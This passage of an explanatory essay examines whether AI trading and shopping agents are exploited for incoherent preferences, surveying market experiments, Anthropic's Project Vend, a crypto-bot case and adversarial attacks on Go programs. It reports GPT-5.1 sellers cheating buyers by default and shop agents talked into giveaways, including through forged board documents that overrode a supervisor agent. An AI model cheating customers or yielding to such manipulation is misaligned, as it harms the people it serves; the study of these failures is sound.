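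The sellers' questions about budgets are the study's closest example of an AI finding a weakness by itself. The sellers were mainly instructed to maximize profit, so the models may have come up with the tactic without help. But the tactic relied on the buyer disclosing information, and that would weaken a coherent buyer's bargaining position too. Accepting a price above retail is harder to reconcile with coherent choice, if the buyer could have bought the phone elsewhere for $1,000.

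### Trading for colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for one week on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each of whom had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then made all the decisions themselves.

The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the Opus markets was real, meaning that employees exchanged the goods afterward. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

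For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13% of that. In one example, a broken bicycle sold between the same two people for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. The average differences may be somewhat too large, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

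The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily explain. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bicycle has no obvious way of knowing that another agent could have got $65.

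The choice of model mattered more than the principal's instructions to bargain hard, which made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The trial wasn't designed to encourage exploitation, and agents that were mostly clearing out closets had little opportunity to run a money pump.

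### Cheating on services

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used GPT-5.1 to play both sides of a market where buyers may never learn whether they needed what they bought, like a driver who pays for a new gearbox. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be large or small, but only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 points and solves both. The buyer gains 10 points if the treatment works and has to pay even if it doesn't. Staying out of the market is worth 1.6 points.

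Sellers can cheat by providing too little treatment or too much. They can also provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, except in versions of the market where buyers can see which treatment they received. In those versions, a careful buyer can predict what a selfish seller will do by working out which treatment earns it more:

| Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Seller's profit on each | What a selfish seller does | Buyer's average gain |
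|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 and 0 | Always provides the cheap treatment | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 and 2 | Always provides the expensive treatment | 2 |

Prices of 3 and 6 look better than prices of 3 and 7 but leave the buyer 3 points worse off on average. The GPT-5.1 buyers tended to miss this. They looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the prices revealed about the seller's incentives.

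The GPT-5.1 sellers tried to cheat when they could, even when the researchers hadn't told them to be selfish. They kept cheating in markets that lasted 16 rounds, and letting buyers recognize a seller who had cheated them made little consistent difference. Instructions to care about fairness or everyone's total gain nearly eliminated cheating in single-round markets. Over 16 rounds, sellers with the fairness instruction rarely provided too little treatment but more often provided too much.

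Erlei and Meub compared their results with an earlier experiment on people. In the AI markets, more buyers took part, prices were lower, and a few sellers got more of the business. Buyers also received a much larger share of the total gains. The AI sellers were willing to cheat, but they don't seem to have exploited buyers more successfully than people did. They competed so hard on price that much of the benefit went to the buyers.

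A buyer who chooses prices of 3 and 6 may be coherent but wrong to expect honesty from the seller.

### Adapting to other traders

A stronger model might also profit by predicting how weaker ones will behave. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where six traders forecast the price of an asset over 50 rounds. The forecasts themselves determine the price:

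price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 60, which is also its price if everyone forecasts 60. If traders expect the price to rise, their forecasts push it up, which can start a bubble. Each trader earns up to 1,300 points a round for an accurate forecast and nothing for one that is off by more than 7.

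Some leading models kept the price close to 60 when they traded only with copies of themselves. When they traded with models that followed trends, they began to follow trends too. They sometimes earned more than the less sophisticated models by doing this, but it could also make prices more volatile. The Caltech-style markets described earlier were calmer, perhaps partly because most contained copies of only one model.

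Saxena and colleagues say that the advanced models can exploit weaker ones, but the weaker models don't necessarily lose money as a result. Suppose five traders forecast 105 every round. If the sixth always forecasts 60, the price is about 95.7 and nobody earns anything. If the sixth forecasts 102 instead, the price is about 102.4. The sixth then earns the most, 1,296 points a round, because it anticipated the others' forecasts, but the others also gain, earning 1,118 each.

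In a real market, a trader who sold at 102 before a crash would profit at the expense of an overoptimistic buyer. But the study doesn't show that AI traders adapt faster than people. Economists already describe people in this kind of experiment as switching to whichever forecasting method has worked best recently.

### Telling the truth when a lie might pay

An AI that looked for every advantage would sometimes lie about what it wanted. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether LLM agents do this in markets that match people with jobs, high schools or nursery places. In one common method, deferred acceptance, each pupil applies to her favorite school. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants it prefers and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. A school can drop a pupil if an applicant it prefers applies later,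 and this continues until no applications are left to make. A pupil can't gain by lying about her ranking, because applying to her favorite school first doesn't hurt her chances elsewhere.

The AI agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. Truthful reporting is the best strategy under deferred acceptance, but people may not realise this or may distrust the system. The AI agents were also more truthful than people under a modified version that aims to give pupils places they like better, where lying can sometimes help. They may have missed a chance to gain by lying, or been unwilling to lie. They may also have been right to be honest, since a successful lie usually depends on what everyone else reports.

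The agents that Hoshino and colleagues studied don't appear to find and use every opportunity quickly. They weren't always more truthful under top trading cycles, a method in which lying can't help, than under the modified version of deferred acceptance. If they had been calculating when lying would help, they should have been most honest under top trading cycles. When the researchers let agents negotiate freely instead, the matches were generally less stable and less efficient than those produced by formal methods.

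### Baiting automated traders

A case from 2023 shows how people can use an automated trader's predictable behavior against it. US prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of taking about $25 million in 12 seconds from trading bots on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

The bots were trying to profit from other traders. 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains their method, known as a sandwich attack. A bot sees that someone is about to buy a coin and buys some first. The other person's purchase pushes the price up further, and the bot then sells. It might buy at $1.00 and sell at $1.05 moments later. No human trader could do this by hand as quickly. But the method relies on seeing an order and acting before it goes through, so it works just as well on customers with perfectly consistent preferences.

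Two brothers accused of stealing from cryptocurrency trading bots spent months preparing and learned how the bots traded, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 announcement of the charges, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*. The indictment alleged that they then proposed at least eight transactions that they knew the bots would try to profit from. The bots responded by spending about $25 million on coins that were hard to sell, according to the indictment as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*.

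The bots were programmed to resell the coins immediately at a higher price. Prosecutors said the brothers used a software bug to access and alter the pending trades. According to DL News, the brothers allegedly obtained the money the bots had paid, while the bots could no longer make their final sales. The bots' predictability made the bait work, but it probably wouldn't have been enough without the bug, because the bots could have completed those sales and made their usual profit.

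The brothers relied on the bots' false assumption that their trades would happen in the planned order. This was not a money pump, because it would have worked even if the bots' preferences were consistent.

A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026, which spared them a retrial. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke found no evidence of a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that mattered to the victims' decisions. Without one, the brothers couldn't be guilty of wire fraud or the related charges. She also noted that they hadn't traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. She did not decide whether their conduct was moral or broke any other law.

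The brothers' lawyers argued in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) that the bots' own trades caused the losses. At a later hearing, one of the lawyers said that the bait included no promise about the order of trades (DL News, *Court dispatch*). A seller who ran a money pump on a shopping agent without lying to it could offer a similar defense, although consumer law might still forbid the scheme.

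### Speed, skill and willingness

Speed probably doesn't limit AI exploiters. A seller looking for cycles among ten products would need to ask about 45 pairs. Two AI agents could finish in a few minutes, while most human shoppers would walk away. Andrews and Sarkar built each of their Dutch books from only 14 answers and a standard calculation. The alleged scheme in the Ethereum case took months to prepare and seconds to carry out.

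Skill matters more, at least in bargaining. But a seller that already has the 45 answers doesn't need to negotiate well to find a cycle, because a short program can do it. It may be harder to realize that the buyer's preferences could contain a cycle and that it would be worth asking about them. None of these experiments shows one AI discovering another's incoherence without instructions to look for it. Dragonevskiy built an artificial trader to bet on a model's contradictions, and the AI that rewrote product descriptions had instructions to make them appeal to the buying agent.

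The experiments also gave AI sellers little chance to discover a money pump. Zhu and colleagues' sellers haggled over one product at a time, and Erlei and Meub's sold a single service each round. An AI that never ran a money pump in these experiments might still run one in a shop where it could keep offering the same customer upgrades and exchanges.

An AI seller's willingness to exploit a buyer depends partly on what its principal wants. GPT-5.1 cheated by default, but a sentence or two about caring for others changed its behavior substantially. The researchers called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", and a model might be more willing to cheat in such an abstract game than when serving a real customer. But a model that refuses to commit fraud might still be willing to run a money pump, as a respectable company might.

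None of these studies measured how long an AI or a person takes to find a weakness, so the assumption that AI finds it sooner remains untested. Researchers could test it by pairing AI and human sellers with a buyer whose preferences form a cycle, paying the sellers according to their profits, and not telling them about the flaw. They could then count how many offers the AI and human sellers made before they started charging the buyer for trades that led back to the item it started with.

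## Whether losses lead to repair, and what repair changes

When an AI agent loses money on bad trades, nothing changes unless its principal notices the loss and someone repairs the agent. The repair may still leave its choices as inconsistent as before. A rule can block a particular trick, and a supervisor or spending limit can cap the losses, but only training clearly makes the model itself more coherent.

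### Who loses the money and who can fix the agent

When a household's shopping agent overpays, the household loses the money. The company that runs the shopping service can change the agent's instructions and tools, and the company that trained the model can retrain it, but neither company has lost anything yet.

Developers are most likely to hear about losses that are large, sudden or funny. In late 2025, an AI agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal gave away nearly all its stock. A public database of AI incidents now lists the newspaper's account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Small losses spread across thousands of shoppers attract no such attention. People can also miss larger losses, as employees with weaker agents apparently did in Anthropic's office market.

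Liability could make a developer care about losses that customers never report. If a court made the developer in the earlier example repay the $1,000 a day that its shoppers lose, a $20,000 patch would pay for itself in 20 days. But someone would first have to prove the loss and show that the developer was responsible, which may be difficult if the agent accepted every offer and the seller told no lies.

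Customers could also put pressure on developers by switching agents if they knew which one would do better, and published tests can help them find out. In the 2026 test of fake Christmas deals, Claude Opus was the only model that never bought one. A shopper could use that result to choose an agent, but choosing this way rewards developers for making agents that spot fraud, not for making them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar's comparison of models by guaranteed betting loss is closer to what a shopper would need, but few shoppers are likely to consult it.

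### A shopkeeper that gave in to its customers

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic could watch its own model's losses as they happened. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

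Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and many others then used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

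Claudius didn't learn from its losses the way Chu and Chu's volunteers did. One employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This reversal looks incoherent in an agent that was supposed to make a profit, but Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. An agent that cares more about pleasing customers than about profit could consistently give away tungsten cubes, so more coherent choices alone might not have kept the shop from failing.

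### Rules, supervisors and spending limits

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published that December, reports that the company switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could collect payment before placing an order. The company also instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. As the second phase went on, weeks with losses largely disappeared.

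The company considers the required research one of the most effective changes. It's hard to say how much any one change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so Claudius faced less pressure to give them.

Adding a supervisor was less successful. Anthropic introduced a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's CEO. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

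Replacing discounts with refunds can cost more than it saves. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and each month gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten full refunds. Cutting the discounts by 80% saves $160, but tripling the number of refunds costs another $200. Anthropic suggests that the real shop may have started making money despite its CEO.

Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and the company thinks this is why it had many of the same blind spots. For example, neither agent objected to a contract that fixed the price of 400 pounds of onions in advance. An employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Copies of a forecasting model add little information when they make the same mistakes, and a copy of an agent adds little as its supervisor for the same reason.

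The Wall Street Journal tried both versions of the shopkeeper. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, wrote an account that To Vima republished. The first version stuck to its rules until a reporter sent it more than 140 messages and persuaded it to make everything free for a day. After a colleague cited a fake company rule, it stopped charging altogether. At one point the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

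The second version used a newer model and had Cash as its supervisor, and for a while it refused to cut prices. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages produced forged documents in which a board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Cash eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

A spending limit didn't prevent any of this. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. A limit on purchases can't stop an agent from giving away stock it already has. The small budget did limit the total loss, and an agent with few assets is a less attractive target.

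A coherent agent that believed the forged documents would also have given everything away, so the newsroom mostly exploited something other than incoherence in Claudius. The trials show that visible losses can prompt a developer to make repairs, at least when it is looking for failures. After the first phase, Anthropic had suggested that reinforcement learning could eventually reward sound business decisions, but it hadn't trained a model specifically for shopkeeping or added new defenses against manipulation, so the trials don't test whether training would have worked better.

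### Penalties that disappear when choices are coherent

In *Revealed Rationality*, Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes measuring incoherence and training models to reduce it. He starts from theorems that give the exact conditions under which some set of beliefs or preferences could explain a set of choices. From each theorem he derives a penalty that is zero when such an explanation exists and positive when it doesn't. A developer could invent thousands of choice problems, compute the penalty from the model's answers, and train the model to lower it, all without knowing the right answers.

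The penalty for inconsistent probabilities is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of bets, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar used. It works like this for forecasts of rain:

| Chance of rain | Chance of no rain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 0 |

The first row shows Peterson's bettor, who loses 10 cents on two $1 tickets. The last two rows both score zero, even though their probabilities for the weather differ, because the penalty measures only whether the probabilities in a row are consistent with each other.

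For purchases, the model would choose baskets of goods at different prices. The penalty is the smallest percentage by which all the budgets must shrink for the choices to stop conflicting. The bread and milk shopper spent $5 each week when the other week's basket would have cost $4. Her conflict disappears if each budget counts as only $4, so her penalty is 20%. This measure can miss a conflict when another basket costs exactly as much as the budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem with probability one. The money pump index catches every conflict, but it can jump when a choice changes slightly, so it could be awkward to use in training.

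His last penalty tests whether beliefs and preferences fit together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Budget | What the model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60 cents | 40 cents | $10.60 | 11 rain, 10 dry |
| Second choice | 40 cents | 60 cents | $26.00 | 20 rain, 30 dry |

These purchases pass the grocery test, because the second set of tickets would have cost $24 at the first prices, far more than the model had. But a buyer who dislikes risk would choose more rain tickets at the first prices only if they thought the chance of rain was at least 60%. The second choice implies they thought it was at most 40%, so no single belief fits both choices. The penalty is about 9%, because reducing the 11 rain tickets by that much, to match the 10 dry ones, removes the conflict. Andrews says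 nobody appears to have run this kind of test on language models.

He would give the model one role for each batch of questions, because different roles need not share the same beliefs or preferences. Ann's agent, for example, should be free to value a sea view more than Bob's does. Within a role, he would also pose the same problem in different words and count any conflict between the model's answers against it. This could reduce the contradictions between conversations that might cost Ann money.

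### What training for consistency has achieved

Andrews reports no training experiments of his own, but he cites some encouraging ones. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for accurate forecasts, the models also produced fewer contradictions that someone could bet against, although the training didn't target these directly. Qiu and colleagues trained models on the predictions of a program that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities from new evidence. The models became much better at this kind of updating, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Developers may therefore get some coherence as a by-product of training for accuracy, without anyone losing money first.

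Training against contradictions can also fail. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model on facts and against an artificial trader, two of four runs collapsed. The model could avoid losing to the trader by giving everything a 50% chance, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities largely solved this. The table shows the results, with contradictions measured as guaranteed profit per dollar bet.

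| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Also trained against the trader and for accurate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation | 23.7 cents | 28.2 cents | 0.15 cents |
| The same statement in two question formats | 9.7 cents | 11.6 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Chains of comparisons the trader never bet on | 0.36 cents | 2.0 cents | 0.15 cents |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

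Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but less coherent, most clearly in the chains of comparisons. A developer who trains an agent to fix one weakness could therefore make its other choices less consistent. Instructions can have a similar effect. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or another expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

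The combined training also improved the chains, which suggests the benefits can spread beyond the contradictions a developer targets. But the model was small by current standards, and the method was less reliable on a larger one, which lost much of its accuracy in one of four runs.

Andrews warns that coherence does not guarantee good behavior, since a model could pass all his tests and still have terrible beliefs or goals. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models had more coherent values, some of them unappealing, but he notes that later tests still found a lot of incoherence.

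### Go programs and the attacks that came back

Attack and repair have a longer history in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, a leading free Go program. The first used a trick that involved passing, which the researchers could patch by hand, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. The second got KataGo to build a loop-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group.

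This circular attack won 97% of games against the KataGo network it targeted, although the attacking program lost to human amateurs. It also worked on several other Go programs, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without a computer.

KataGo's training began to include circular positions in December 2022. By May 2023, a new version was beating the original attacker in 94% of games without looking ahead. But the researchers trained the attacker further, and it started winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defense against newly trained attackers. The win rates below aren't directly comparable, because the defended programs searched ahead by different amounts.

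| Defense | New attacker's win rate | Computing used for the attack, as a share of the defended program's |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made circular positions | 92% | 8% |
| Same defense, against a trick that isn't circular | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 90% | 26% |
| Same defense, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | Under 5% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | Not given |

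The defenses did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program searched eight times as much. Training the program to resist known attacks also took little computing, about one-eighteenth of what finding them took over the nine rounds. But the program mostly learned to resist the versions it had seen. The next attack usually involved another circular group with a slightly different shape, which a human could have handled in much the same way as the earlier ones.

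This may be because an attacker tends to find one or two flaws and keep using them without discovering the many others, as one of KataGo's developers suggested in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. The defender therefore learns little about the remaining flaws from the attacks.

Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined two types of neural network and cut the chance of falling for the circular attack from 70% to 24%. The test used 24 existing games, so a newly trained attacker might do better. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges most of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved.

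KataGo has since released a network based on transformers, the design behind large language models. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that this network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But the other type of network that Tseng and colleagues tested was also a transformer, so the design alone may not stop circular attacks.

Software repair shows a similar pattern. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports that an AI attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed a program's code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), game-playing agents that had trained against other agents were generally harder to exploit, but a new attacker learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

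Defense was easier in a puzzle from *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), where AI-written programs had to protect a password while still answering harmless questions. Within ten rounds of improvement, none of the test attackers could get the password. But those attackers came from an earlier experiment and didn't adapt to the new defenses. The KataGo versions trained on circular positions also did well against attackers that didn't change.

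### Whether quick repair relieves the pressure

Money pumps may be easier to block than attacks on Go programs. KataGo misjudges positions, and it's hard to write a rule that covers every kind of circular group. The software check described earlier, which compares each new booking with ones the agent has given up, could catch a typical money pump however many hotels the cycle included. It would work less well if a seller disguised the offers, for example by adding breakfast to the room or selling it under another name. The operator might then have to keep adding rules, much as KataGo's developers kept adding positions.

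If the check works, sellers can no longer profit from the cycle, so the operator has little reason to make the model's preferences more coherent. Customers of other companies that use the same model could still lose money, because the check is only in one company's software. The developer could protect every company's customers by retraining the model.

Training becomes more attractive when new flaws turn up quickly. Suppose a rule that fixes one flaw costs $2,000 and training for general consistency costs $200,000. If sellers find ten flaws a year, the rules will take ten years to cost as much as the training. If AI sellers find ten a week, they will take ten weeks. But this is a reason to train only if training also fixes flaws that nobody has found yet. Dragonevskiy's results are some reason to hope it does, though the history of Go is a reason to doubt it.

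If developers patch flaws fast, sellers might never find them that quickly, because a search loses money when the patch arrives before the seller breaks even. On balance, quick repair seems more likely to relieve the pressure from money pumps than to strengthen it into pressure for general coherence. Developers have other reasons to train models to forecast accurately and reason carefully, and that training may make the models' choices more consistent even if no seller exploits them.
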